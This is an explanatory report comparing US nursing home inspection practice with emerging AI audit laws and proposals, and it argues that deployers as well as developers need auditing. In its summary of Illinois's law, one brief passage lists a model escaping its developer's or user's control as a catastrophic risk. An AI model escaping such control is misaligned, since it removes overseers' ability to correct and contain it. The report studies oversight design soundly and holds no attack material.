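# What nursing home inspection research reveals about auditing deployed AI systems

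## How nursing homes are inspected

A nursing home is a residence that provides nursing care around the clock. Some residents are recovering from a hospital stay, while others need help with bathing, eating and using the toilet for months or years. In the United States, about 1.2 million people live in 14,700 nursing homes, according to *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Government owns 6% of homes, but Medicare (federal health insurance, mainly for people over 65) or Medicaid (joint federal and state cover for people on low incomes) is the main payer for three-quarters of residents, according to Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025).

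To receive that money, a home must meet federal standards. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees both programmes, sets the standards and pays an agency in each state (the "state agency") to inspect homes on site. US regulators call these inspections "surveys". A deficiency is a recorded failure to meet a federal requirement.

Auditors of deployed AI systems face a problem that nursing home regulators have worked on for decades. Nursing home residents are often too ill or confused to judge their care or to leave, and a job applicant screened out by software is in a similarly weak position. Private organisations provide the service, outsiders cannot easily see its quality, and the main check is an occasional visit from someone who works elsewhere. An AI audit usually checks the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer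 screening applicants or a hospital triaging patients. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system. A third-party audit is a check against a stated standard by someone who is neither the deployer nor the developer. No known study directly tests whether findings about nursing homes hold for such audits, so any lesson is an inference. That inference is weaker where an auditor can rerun an AI system's past decisions from stored records, because nursing home inspectors cannot do the same with past care.

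### When inspectors come

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) traces the inspection schedule to a 1987 federal law. State agencies must inspect every home without warning at least once every 15 months, and roughly once a year on average. Under the current rules in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026), a state may inspect homes with excellent records less often and homes with poor records more often, as long as it keeps to the 15-month limit and its average interval stays within 12 months. CMS places the persistently worst homes in each state in a Special Focus Facility programme, and these must get a standard inspection at least every six months. There is no minimum gap between visits.

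Gandhi and colleagues found that 74% of inspections took place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Some homes wait much longer, partly because state agencies are short of staff. KFF found that 87% of homes had received a standard inspection in the 15 months to May 2026. About 10% had their last one between January 2024 and February 2025, and the remaining 3% had theirs before January 2024.

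CMS wants the visits to be a surprise so that inspectors are more likely to see the care residents typically get. State agencies must vary the day of the week and the time of the month between inspections, and should avoid the month of the previous inspection if they can. At least one standard inspection in ten must begin on a weekend, before 6 a.m., or after 5 p.m., and at least half of those must begin on a weekend. The team normally has to stay for five consecutive hours and return the next day. Otherwise it could introduce itself on a Friday, leave, and give the home a weekend to prepare. The state ombudsman, an official who represents residents, learns the planned date but must keep it strictly confidential.

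### The visit

A standard inspection team must include members of more than one profession and at least one registered nurse. CMS encourages states to add social workers, dietitians or pharmacists where a home's residents or known problems call for them. Inspectors must pass a federal test before working unsupervised. They may not inspect a home if they have worked there in the past two years, have a financial interest in it, or have an immediate family member living there.

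The number of inspectors depends on the size of the home. For a home with 80 residents, CMS's *Long Term Care Survey Process (LTCSP) Procedure Guide* (2026) recommends three inspectors, an initial pool of about 24 residents and a final sample of 18. Work begins off site, no more than five business days before the visit. The team coordinator reads the last statement of deficiencies, the complaints made since then and the home's staffing data, and asks the ombudsman about any concerns. Software selects some residents in advance, using clinical assessments the home has submitted.

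When the team arrives, the coordinator meets the administrator, and one inspector makes a short first visit to the kitchen. The others go straight to the rooms, without staff and without waiting for the home to produce a list of residents. They briefly check on every resident the team has not already selected, and ask a few questions if something seems wrong. CMS gives the example of a woman whose assessment shows weight loss. The inspector sees that she has finished her breakfast. She explains that she likes the food, and that she lost her appetite during a cold a couple of months ago but has regained the weight, so the inspector leaves her out of the pool.

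Each inspector observes about eight residents, interviews them where possible and checks their records. This first stage takes eight to ten hours. From this pool, the team then selects a final sample of residents whose care may have fallen short and investigates those cases in depth. Because inspectors choose the sample for signs of poor care, the share of sampled residents with a problem can't be used as an estimate for the whole home.

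Besides the individual cases, the team checks the home's kitchen and dining rooms, infection control, medicine storage, nurse staffing and quality committee. Inspectors interview the residents' council and watch staff hand out medicines. An error rate of 5% or more counts as a deficiency. The team meets for about half an hour at the end of each day to compare notes. Gandhi and colleagues put the average time on site at 4.9 days. About 12% of homes, all with top overall ratings, qualify for a shorter inspection that CMS (2026) scheduled to begin in September 2026.

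The visit ends with an exit conference, to which the team also invites the ombudsman and one or two residents. Inspectors describe their preliminary findings, and the home can offer further evidence. Inspectors may not praise the home in general terms or advise it on how to comply. They also may not reveal what severity grade they have in mind, because a supervisor still has to review the findings. The exception is when residents are in immediate danger.

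### How inspectors grade a deficiency

After that review, the state agency issues the statement of deficiencies, which lists everything the team found wrong and the evidence for each item. Inspectors can cite a home for more than 200 kinds of violation. Gandhi and colleagues report that from 2013 to 2019, inspectors found an average of 5.5 deficiencies per inspection, and at least one in about 84% of inspections.

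The inspection team gives every deficiency a letter grade from A to L for its scope and severity. It decides severity first, starting at the highest level and working down until one fits, and then decides how widespread the problem is.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4: immediate jeopardy | J | K | L |
| Level 3: actual harm short of immediate jeopardy | G | H | I |
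| Level 2: no actual harm, potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Level 1: no actual harm, potential for minimal harm | A | B | C |

Immediate jeopardy means the home's non-compliance has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment or death. An isolated problem affects one resident or very few. A pattern affects more than a few residents, or the same resident repeatedly. A widespread problem occurs throughout the home, or results from a failure in its systems that could affect a large portion of residents.

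KFF published examples from a selection of inspection reports. In a case graded D, staff did not answer dependent residents' call bells promptly. In a case graded G, staff had left a resident's bed rail down, and the resident fell out of bed and broke a thigh bone. In a case graded J, the home failed to make sure that a cognitively impaired resident got the thickened drinks they needed to avoid breathing liquid into their lungs. KFF's extract from that report mentions no injury, but the finding ranks above the broken leg because, under the definition of immediate jeopardy, likely serious harm counts as much as serious harm that has happened. The top grades therefore depend on what an inspector predicts as well as what the inspector saw.

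When a failure puts residents at risk throughout a home but harms only one, inspectors must grade it by the worst outcome. The deficiency becomes a G, "actual harm, isolated", so someone who reads only the letter will not learn that the failure was widespread. CMS tells teams to enlarge the sample in such cases to find out whether more residents have been harmed.

A home passes if all its deficiencies are graded A, B or C, which CMS calls substantial compliance. A grade of F, or any grade from H to L, counts as substandard quality of care if the deficiency involves a requirement closely tied to residents' care and rights. The team must then carry out an extended inspection, either during the standard one or within 14 days of it, and review staff training, the home's written policies and additional resident assessments.

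KFF counted about 137,000 deficiencies across nursing homes' most recent rounds of inspections. About 6,700 of them (5%) involved actual harm or immediate jeopardy, and 5,900 of those were isolated cases. Another 93% of the total were level 2, and 69% of these were isolated, so isolated level 2 deficiencies (rated D) made up nearly two-thirds of all deficiencies. Although serious deficiencies were a small share of the total, 28% of homes had at least one, and poorly staffed homes had them more often.

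### Complaints

Anyone, including residents and relatives, can complain about a nursing home to the state agency, which sends inspectors if the complaint suggests a violation that only a visit could confirm. A complaint inspection focuses on the allegation and does not require a nurse on the team, but inspectors may look into other concerns and can expand the visit into a full standard inspection. State agencies can also save open complaints for the next standard inspection. In the home with 80 residents, up to eight of the 18 residents sampled can be people named in complaints or in the home's own incident reports.

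One in four of the deficiencies in KFF's count came from complaint inspections. These visits bring inspectors in between yearly inspections, and they draw on reports from people who see the care every day.

### What follows the visit

For every deficiency above grade A, the home has ten calendar days to submit a plan of correction that states what it will do and by what date. Within the same ten days, it can informally dispute a finding with the agency that inspected it. The home can argue that a deficiency never existed, but it can challenge the grade only if the grade amounts to substandard quality of care or immediate jeopardy. It cannot argue that inspectors treat other homes more leniently.

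Inspectors act faster on findings of immediate jeopardy than on other problems. As soon as the state agency agrees with the finding, the team notifies the administrator, while still on the visit, and asks for a written plan to remove the danger immediately. If the danger remains when the visit ends, inspectors must return in person to confirm that it is gone.

For other deficiencies, the state agency checks the corrections through up to three revisits. Most revisits are on site and cover only the deficiencies found in the original inspection. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the first two usually take place within 12 weeks of the inspection and the third must take place within 24 weeks, and 99.4% of inspections have had their last revisit by week 20. A home that has not corrected every deficiency within six months risks losing its Medicare and Medicaid contracts.

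The full list of sanctions is longer:

- termination of the provider agreement
- denial of payment for new admissions
- denial of payment for all residents
- a temporary manager
- civil money penalties, which are fines
- state monitoring
- a directed plan of correction
- directed in-service training
- transfer of residents
- closure of the home and transfer of its residents
- other state remedies that CMS has approved

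### Publication and the star rating

CMS publishes the statement of deficiencies from each home's latest inspection, with a redacted version of the inspectors' full notes, on a website called Care Compare. *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, lets readers search these reports by home, county or word. It now holds more than 90,000 reports.

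Few families will read a statement of deficiencies, so CMS also summarizes the results in its *Five-Star Quality Rating System*. Each home gets one to five stars overall, with separate ratings for inspections, staffing and quality measures such as the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotic drugs. CMS sets the cut-off points for inspection stars state by state, so a home's inspection rating shows how it compares with others in its state, not whether it meets a fixed national standard.

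Since July 2025, three-quarters of a nursing home's inspection rating has come from its latest standard inspection and from complaint and infection-control inspections in the past 12 months (CMS, *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare*, 2025). The remaining quarter comes from the previous standard inspection and from complaint and infection-control inspections from one to three years ago. CMS used to count a third standard inspection, but backlogs had made some of those results too old to reflect the home's current condition. Dropping that inspection changed the rating of about one home in five.

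A nursing home's overall rating starts from its inspection stars. According to Chen and Dillender, the rating moves up or down only when the home's staffing or quality measures are very good or very bad, and a home with one inspection star can have no more than two stars overall. A few days of observation therefore largely determine the rating that families see and that hospital staff may consult when they refer patients. This gives homes a commercial reason to do well on those days, in addition to avoiding sanctions.

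### Records of the days between visits

Nursing homes are unusual because records show how they operate all year, whereas regulators in most industries see a firm's behavior only on inspection days. Gandhi and colleagues combine three kinds of records. The first is the Payroll-Based Journal, a federal database of the hours each direct-care worker works each day at every certified home. Because it comes from payroll, it can be audited and is harder to embellish than a home's own estimate of its staffing. The second is clinical assessments, which describe every resident's condition at admission, at discharge and at regular intervals in between, though the homes supply these themselves. The third is Medicare data, which include deaths even when a resident dies somewhere else, since nearly all residents are enrolled. Using inspection dates, researchers can compare a home's staffing and its residents'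 survival in the weeks just after inspectors leave with the same measures a year later, when the next inspection is due.

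## What AI audit laws and proposals require, and of whom

A nursing home does not choose its inspectors, and federal rules define what it must achieve. Under the AI audit laws of 2026, the audited company hires its own auditor, and under the first of these laws it also writes much of the standard.

That law is Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which covers companies that develop the largest AI models. California followed in September 2026 with three laws. SB 813 sets up a state scheme for approving expert auditors (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 1119 requires audits of companion chatbots that children can use (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion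 draft called the Great American AI Act. This report relies on the summary of that draft in a bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1119 | California SB 813 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Operators of companion chatbots open to children; those with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 | Volunteers only | Large frontier developers |
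| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, which also pays | The operator | The client, which may pay market rates | The developer, from federally licensed bodies |
| Standard | The Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | The Act's child safety rules | Methods the auditor proposes when it applies for state approval | The Act's rules, and whether the developer's framework is adequate |
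| When | Every year from 2028 | By January 2029, then every two years, and before updates that raise the risk to children | Whenever the client wants; state criteria due by January 2028 | Twice a year |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A high-level summary | No audit results required | Periodic reports of combined findings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | None for going without an audit | Referral to the Attorney General for enforcement |

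### Illinois audits a developer against its own plan

The Illinois audit rule applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, and how it prevents theft of the model. From 1 January 2028, the company must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied.

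The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. But the developer sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by following them. A nursing home can't set its own thresholds, because CMS decides what counts as a medication error and how many are too many. The safeguard for AI audits is that anyone can read and criticise the developer's framework, and the company must publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change.

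The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants falls outside the definition, as does a hospital system that misses very sick patients.

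The Act uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others for use or modification. A hospital that buys access to the model and uses it on patients is a deployer in the ordinary sense, but the Act doesn't require anyone to audit that hospital.

In Illinois, auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to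 have some.

### California certifies auditors before it requires many audits

SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire one. By January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and decide how it will suspend or remove an organisation that falls short.

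According to the California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one for systems that went beyond the legal requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for health care, finance, transport and every other field. The enacted version has no commission. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicants qualify. Two approved auditors could therefore examine the same system by different methods.

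One reason for a company to volunteer for an audit is protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit performed to a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law firm Cooley, writing about the Illinois audits, warns that an audit report can also help the other side, because it may expose gaps between a company's policies and its practice. Companies that expect a good result have the most reason to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme may miss the companies where an audit would find the most problems.

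Under AB 1405, the agency must open its register of auditors by January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer or conduct an audit that the law covers. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred such a move for 12 months after the audit.

SB 1119 applies to any "operator" who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, even if they didn't build the underlying model. It requires audits of operators who let children use their chatbots. The auditor examines whether the operator has followed the law's rules on crisis response, default time limits, advertising and children's data. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep that report confidential.

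The law contains two versions of its audit section, only one of which makes the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The version without that requirement takes effect if AB 1405 is in force by 1 January 2027, which is likely because AB 1405 has passed. Operators must complete their first audits by 1 January 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory for auditors, so unregistered auditors may carry out much of the first round.

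### The federal draft and Virginia's study

The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft as of mid-2026, would go further than the Illinois law in two ways. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors, could suspend them, and would receive their audit results. Auditors would also assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, in addition to whether the developer had followed it. That would close the gap in the Illinois law that lets a company with weak thresholds pass its audit.

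DLA Piper reports that Virginia's SB 384 directs state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have, but does not create one.

### What has happened to duties on deployers

Colorado passed the broadest American law on deployers in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original, SB 24-205, would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to manage the risk of discrimination and carry out an impact assessment every year. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced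 by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

The new law covers technology that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. It requires transparency and record-keeping and gives consumers certain rights. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, businesses had criticised the old law for its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments. Shortly before the bill passed, BillTrack50 (2026) described a 60-day notice period in which a company can fix a problem before the state acts.

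Colorado cut developers' duties as well as deployers'. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists several developer duties that were removed, including providing summaries of training data and telling the Attorney General about known discrimination risks within 90 days. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the new law voids contract terms under which one party would cover another's liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology, so a deployer such as an employer can't use such a clause to pass that liability to its software supplier. The same firm reports special accommodations for insurers, creditors and organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals.

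The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires more of deployers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. The fine for breaching the main deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

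EU countries enforce these duties through market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police product safety. These authorities can demand documents and make unannounced visits to a deployer's premises. That makes them the nearest equivalent to nursing home inspectors, but the Act sets no minimum frequency for their visits. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

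Accreditors may also check how hospitals use AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It said a voluntary certification would follow. Accreditors already send surveyors into hospitals, so they could examine AI without a new inspectorate, but a hospital with poor controls could choose not to apply for the certification.

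The newest audit mandates fall mainly on developers, while Colorado has narrowed deployers' duties and the EU has postponed them. California bills that have not become law also put audit requirements mainly on developers. AB 1018, which was still pending in July 2026, covers automated systems used for consequential decisions. According to the Assembly committee, it would make developers hire the auditors, even though other organisations often make the decisions. An early version of SB 503, on bias in health care AI, covered both developers and health care deployers but required audits only of developers.

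SB 1119 is the main exception among the new laws. A small company that builds a children's chatbot on someone else's model is a deployer, and the law will eventually require it to have an audit. But companies that earn less than $500 million a year are exempt until 2032, so the first audits will cover only large operators, some of which also develop their own models. New York City's Local Law 144, an older exception, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools that employers use. DLA Piper overlooked this law when, in July 2026, it described the Illinois Act as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

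The annual impact assessments that Colorado dropped were self-assessments by deployers, which no outsider had to check. Their removal is therefore limited evidence about audits. No state has yet tried routine outside audits of deployers across health care, employment and lending.

### Why auditing a model does not audit its use

Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores arriving patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of deteriorating rapidly. The developer has tested it thoroughly and found that, with an alert threshold of 30, it flags 45 of every 50 patients who go on to deteriorate. An independent auditor repeats the tests, gets the same result and approves the model.

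The hospital finds that a threshold of 30 produces too many alerts, so a manager raises it to 60. The system now flags only 25 of those 50 patients. Under hospital policy, a nurse should review everyone below the threshold, but the department is busy and nobody does. The model is as accurate as it was when it passed, but 20 more patients in every 50 now go without an alert.

An audit of the developer would be unlikely to find either mistake. An auditor at the hospital could find the threshold in the system's settings and, if the hospital has kept the scores, calculate how many patients the threshold missed. Finding out whether nurses reviewed the output is harder. A log might show that someone clicked "reviewed" on 200 patients in two minutes, which would strongly suggest that nobody properly reviewed them, but often an auditor would have to watch the department at work and talk to staff.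 The EU duties to follow instructions and assign competent oversight are aimed at these failures, but the Illinois audit is not.

The same is true in nursing homes. In KFF's example of the lowered bed rail, checking the factory that made the bed would not have prevented the fall.

### Where should the audit fall?

Scale is the best reason to start with developers. If a thousand employers use the same model to screen applicants, one good audit of the model can reveal a flaw that affects all of them. A thousand separate audits would repeat much of the work, and a small employer might pay more for its audit than for the software. Developers also have information that deployers lack, such as how they trained the model and the results of their internal tests.

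Small deployers may not have enough cases to judge a model's accuracy. In a clinic that sees 24 deteriorating patients a year, a model that catches 90% of them would flag about 22 on average, and one that catches 80% would flag about 19. A gap of two or three patients could easily be chance. The developer can pool results from many sites and detect the difference.

Some of the most serious risks also arise before any ordinary deployer, such as a hospital or employer, is involved, so an audit of the deployer would come too late and examine the wrong organization. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants independent tests of frontier models for such risks, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Amodei compares this to what the Federal Aviation Administration does, and argues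 that the government should be able to block an unsafe model as it would an unsafe aircraft.

The aviation comparison also supports auditing deployers. The FAA certifies airlines and pilots as well as aircraft designs, because a sound aircraft can crash if its operator neglects maintenance. Deployers of an AI system choose its threshold, the patients or applicants they use it on, and the staff who check its results. Those choices differ between sites, so a single audit of the developer can't cover them.

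The Chamber of Commerce opposed a central AI commission, arguing that AI standards need expertise in each sector. That argument also applies to audits. If safe use in a hospital depends on hospital expertise, a general audit of a model will leave a good deal unexamined.

Limited auditing capacity is a more practical obstacle. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it had too few resources and no common procedures. The committee took this as a reason to set rules for auditors first. If the letter is right, requiring every deployer to have an audit next year would probably produce many cheap, superficial audits.

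An auditor could test a model once, at the developer, and then make a shorter check of each deployer's settings, staff and outcomes. This would work poorly where deployers alter the model so heavily that the original test results no longer apply. SB 1119 already lets one audit cover a set of comparable chatbots, and it accepts an audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar. Regulators could also visit the riskiest deployers more often and sample the rest.

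### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels show how deep an independent audit goes, since one auditor might spend a week reading documents that the company selected while another has continuous access to its systems. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The methods needed for the highest levels still need technical work.

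The most useful idea for deployers is that an audit report should state how much confidence it justifies, so that patients and regulators can tell weaker audits from stronger ones. A hospital might get the lowest level if the auditor checked the AI system's settings on one day and reran a sample of past decisions. A higher level would require evidence from the rest of the year, perhaps from logs sent straight to the auditor, as payroll records are used to check nursing home staffing.

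The scheme's allowance for possible deception is also relevant to deployers. Even without a dangerous model to hide, a deployer can mislead an auditor by assigning extra reviewers for the week of the audit or supplying records from its best department. Other parts of the scheme matter less for an employer or a clinic, which usually has no secret model to protect. Continuous checking would fail if the deployer could edit the logs, or if staff made the important decisions in a spreadsheet that the logs didn't capture.

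## Who inspects, who pays and who gets inspected

Many state agencies lack the staff to inspect nursing homes by the deadline set in federal law. In *Uninspected and Neglected* (2023), the Senate Special Committee on Aging reported that 32 state agencies had at least 20% of their inspector posts vacant. One home in nine had not had a standard inspection for two years or more. McKnight's, a news outlet for the long-term care industry, named Kentucky, Alabama and Idaho as the states with the highest vacancy rates. It also reported that at the end of fiscal year 2023, 757 homes had gone more than three years without a standard inspection. In Kentucky, 63.3% of homes had waited that long.

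Judging by KFF's figures for 2026, states have since cleared much of the backlog, but New Jersey is still far behind. *Auditor finds state nursing home inspections are often delayed* (Stainton, 2026) describes a state audit which found that, as of February, inspectors were inspecting each home every 20 months on average. More than a quarter of the state's 350 homes had waited at least two years. New Jersey had eight inspection teams, down from 12, and its contract with a company that backed up the state's inspectors ran out in June.

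New Jersey was also late with more than 80% of its complaint inspections. In one case, inspectors took 215 days to make a visit that was due within three. The auditors found that the state had misclassified nearly a quarter of complaints, which added to the delays.

The shortage is partly due to funding. The federal government covers all reasonable Medicare inspection costs and 75% of Medicaid ones, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the federal health department's inspector general. The national inspection budget has been $397 million since 2015, according to *Nursing Homes*, CMS's web page on the inspection process. HHS OIG gives a slightly higher figure, $407 million, for fiscal year 2023. Meanwhile, states' complaint inspection duties have grown by more than 20%, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical society for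 long-term care.

### Contract inspectors

Twenty-five states reported filling the gap with inspectors from private companies. HHS OIG questioned the 14 of them with the most nursing home residents and found that all 14 could do more to make sure that contract inspectors were qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The states' contracts generally set standards, such as a year of inspection experience, a valid professional licence and a background check. But the states relied on the companies, rather than their own checks, to confirm that inspectors met those standards.

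CMS did not check on contract inspectors either. Its officials told HHS OIG that overseeing them was the states' job and that CMS lacked the staff to do it. CMS did not track which states used contractors, and finding out who had carried out a particular inspection meant searching the records by hand. HHS OIG did not measure whether contract inspectors miss more problems than state employees do, and CMS's records would have made that hard to measure. CMS has agreed to start recording whether each inspector is an employee or a contractor.

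The companies may also have a conflict of interest, because CMS uses some of them for comparative inspections, in which a second team checks the state's findings by inspecting a home soon after the state does. A company could therefore end up checking its own work. HHS OIG reviewed all 167 federal monitoring inspections from fiscal year 2023 to see whether the same contract inspector had worked on both visits, but its report does not give the result.

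Delaware fared better. After outsourcing inspections, it brought all but about 6% of its homes up to date on inspections and cut its complaint backlog by more than 40% in a year, according to McKnight's. The head of the state's nursing home association said members found the contract inspectors professional and well prepared. Their approval is weak evidence that the inspections were thorough, since homes might also like inspectors who find little.

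### What happens when inspections are late

A columnist in McKnight's complained that government agencies often say long gaps between inspections lead to worse care but offer little evidence. *Do Inspection Delays Lead to Quality Decline?*, by Wilson Lin, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and Susan Feng Lu, tested that claim. According to a summary in the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for nursing home residents, longer gaps led to more violations. Quality fell measurably with any delay beyond 15 months, and the effect was especially large beyond 24 months, though nurse staffing did not change.

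States may put off visits to good homes and hurry to bad ones, so a simple comparison of late and punctual inspections would be misleading. According to referees for the MSOM Conference (2026), an operations management meeting, the researchers instead used eight years of data to predict each home's delay from delays at other homes in the same county. The idea is that a shortage of inspectors delays visits to every home in the area, regardless of quality.

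The referees doubted that this fully solves the problem. A county short of nurses may have trouble recruiting both inspectors and care staff, so late inspections and poor care could have the same cause. Longer gaps between inspections can also raise the number of deficiencies found per visit, because inspectors can only record deficiencies when they visit. If a home has one incident every six months that an inspector would cite, an inspector may find two after one year and four after two years, even though the care has not got worse.

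The staffing result is useful for designing audits. CMS receives daily staffing records whether or not inspectors come, so homes may keep up staffing while neglecting things that only a visitor would notice. If deployers behave similarly, a hospital might keep its logged response times steady while nurses stop reading the AI system's explanations. This is a guess based on a disputed result. One referee pointed out that homes have other reasons to maintain staffing, such as keeping current residents and attracting new ones.

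England has no equivalent of the American 15-month limit. Its Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects care homes, hospitals and doctors' surgeries. In 2024 the government asked Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, to review the CQC's performance. Dash found that the CQC had carried out about 7,000 inspections and assessments in 2023–24, down from about 16,000 in 2019–20. The CQC had never rated around one in five of the places it could inspect.

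Dash also found a lack of expertise. The CQC had reorganised its staff so that inspectors specialised less in one type of service. Some hospital inspectors said they had never been in a hospital before, and one care home inspector had never met a person with dementia. An AI audit body that sent general technology auditors into hospitals, banks and schools could have the same problem.

The backlog of American nursing home inspections suggests that a yearly deadline for AI audits will have little effect unless there are enough auditors. That inference is weaker if auditors can do most of the job by rerunning stored decisions, or if companies pay for their own audits, because high fees can draw more people into the work.

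### Shorter inspections for better homes

CMS is responding to the shortage by spending less time in the homes it considers safest. Top-rated homes get the shorter inspection, which CMS calls "risk-based". CMS set the nationwide start for 8 September 2026, and issued revised instructions three weeks later in *Nursing Home Risk-Based Survey National Implementation* (2026).

Hall Render's *CMS Implements Nationwide Risk-Based Surveys For Higher-Performing Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions that the qualifying 12% of homes meet. A home must have five stars overall, at least three stars for staffing and an inspection score in the better half of its state. Inspectors must not have found actual harm, immediate jeopardy or substandard quality of care during the last inspection cycle. The home must have had a standard inspection in the past 18 months and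 must not have changed owners since then. It cannot be a candidate for the Special Focus Facility programme or have a waiver from staffing rules.

Several conditions guard against bad data. A home is disqualified if it fails a federal audit of its payroll records or clinical assessments. It is also disqualified if two or more residents aged 65 or over have received a schizophrenia diagnosis since admission. CMS leaves residents with schizophrenia out of its public measure of antipsychotic use, so a home can improve its score by recording false diagnoses.

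The shorter inspection covers every required area, but inspectors do fewer activities and look at a smaller sample of residents. It takes about half the time on site and fewer inspectors. If inspectors see a safety concern, they must expand the inspection immediately. The state agency must also check for recent problems before starting. The home gets the full inspection if it has a finding of abuse at any level, a pending complaint that suggests immediate jeopardy, or more than three pending complaints of at least medium priority. Complaint inspections do not change.

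Katie Smith Sloan, chief executive of LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, called the change "a significant win" for residents, providers and regulators. CMS argues that shorter inspections will, without extra money, free inspectors for serious complaints and riskier homes. It also hopes that homes will hire more staff to qualify, because qualifying homes get a special icon on Care Compare.

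The savings will probably be modest. Suppose a full inspection takes three inspectors four days, or 12 inspector-days, and the short version takes two inspectors two days, or 4 inspector-days. In a state with 100 such homes, full inspections everywhere would take 1,200 inspector-days. Using the short version in 12 homes would save 96 of those, or 8%, which is less than the growth in complaint work.

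The short inspection may help least in the states with the longest delays. Homes that have gone more than 18 months without a standard inspection don't qualify for it, and New Jersey's average gap is 20 months. Many overdue homes will therefore still need full inspections, although the head of New Jersey's nursing home association told Stainton that the new approach would reduce the state's backlog. The limit makes sense, because an old inspection is weak evidence of a home's current condition.

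### Why a good record may not mean a safe home

Residents' advocates oppose the change. LTCCC argues in *CMS's New Risk-Based Survey Policy for Nursing Homes* (2026) that inspectors miss many violations or grade them too low, so some homes have good records they do not deserve. It adds that a home can decline quickly after a change in managers, staffing or its owners' financial priorities, long before its rating falls. LTCCC would prefer CMS to make inspections more efficient by giving inspectors better guidance on using existing data on problems such as very low staffing or high rates of falls and hospital visits.

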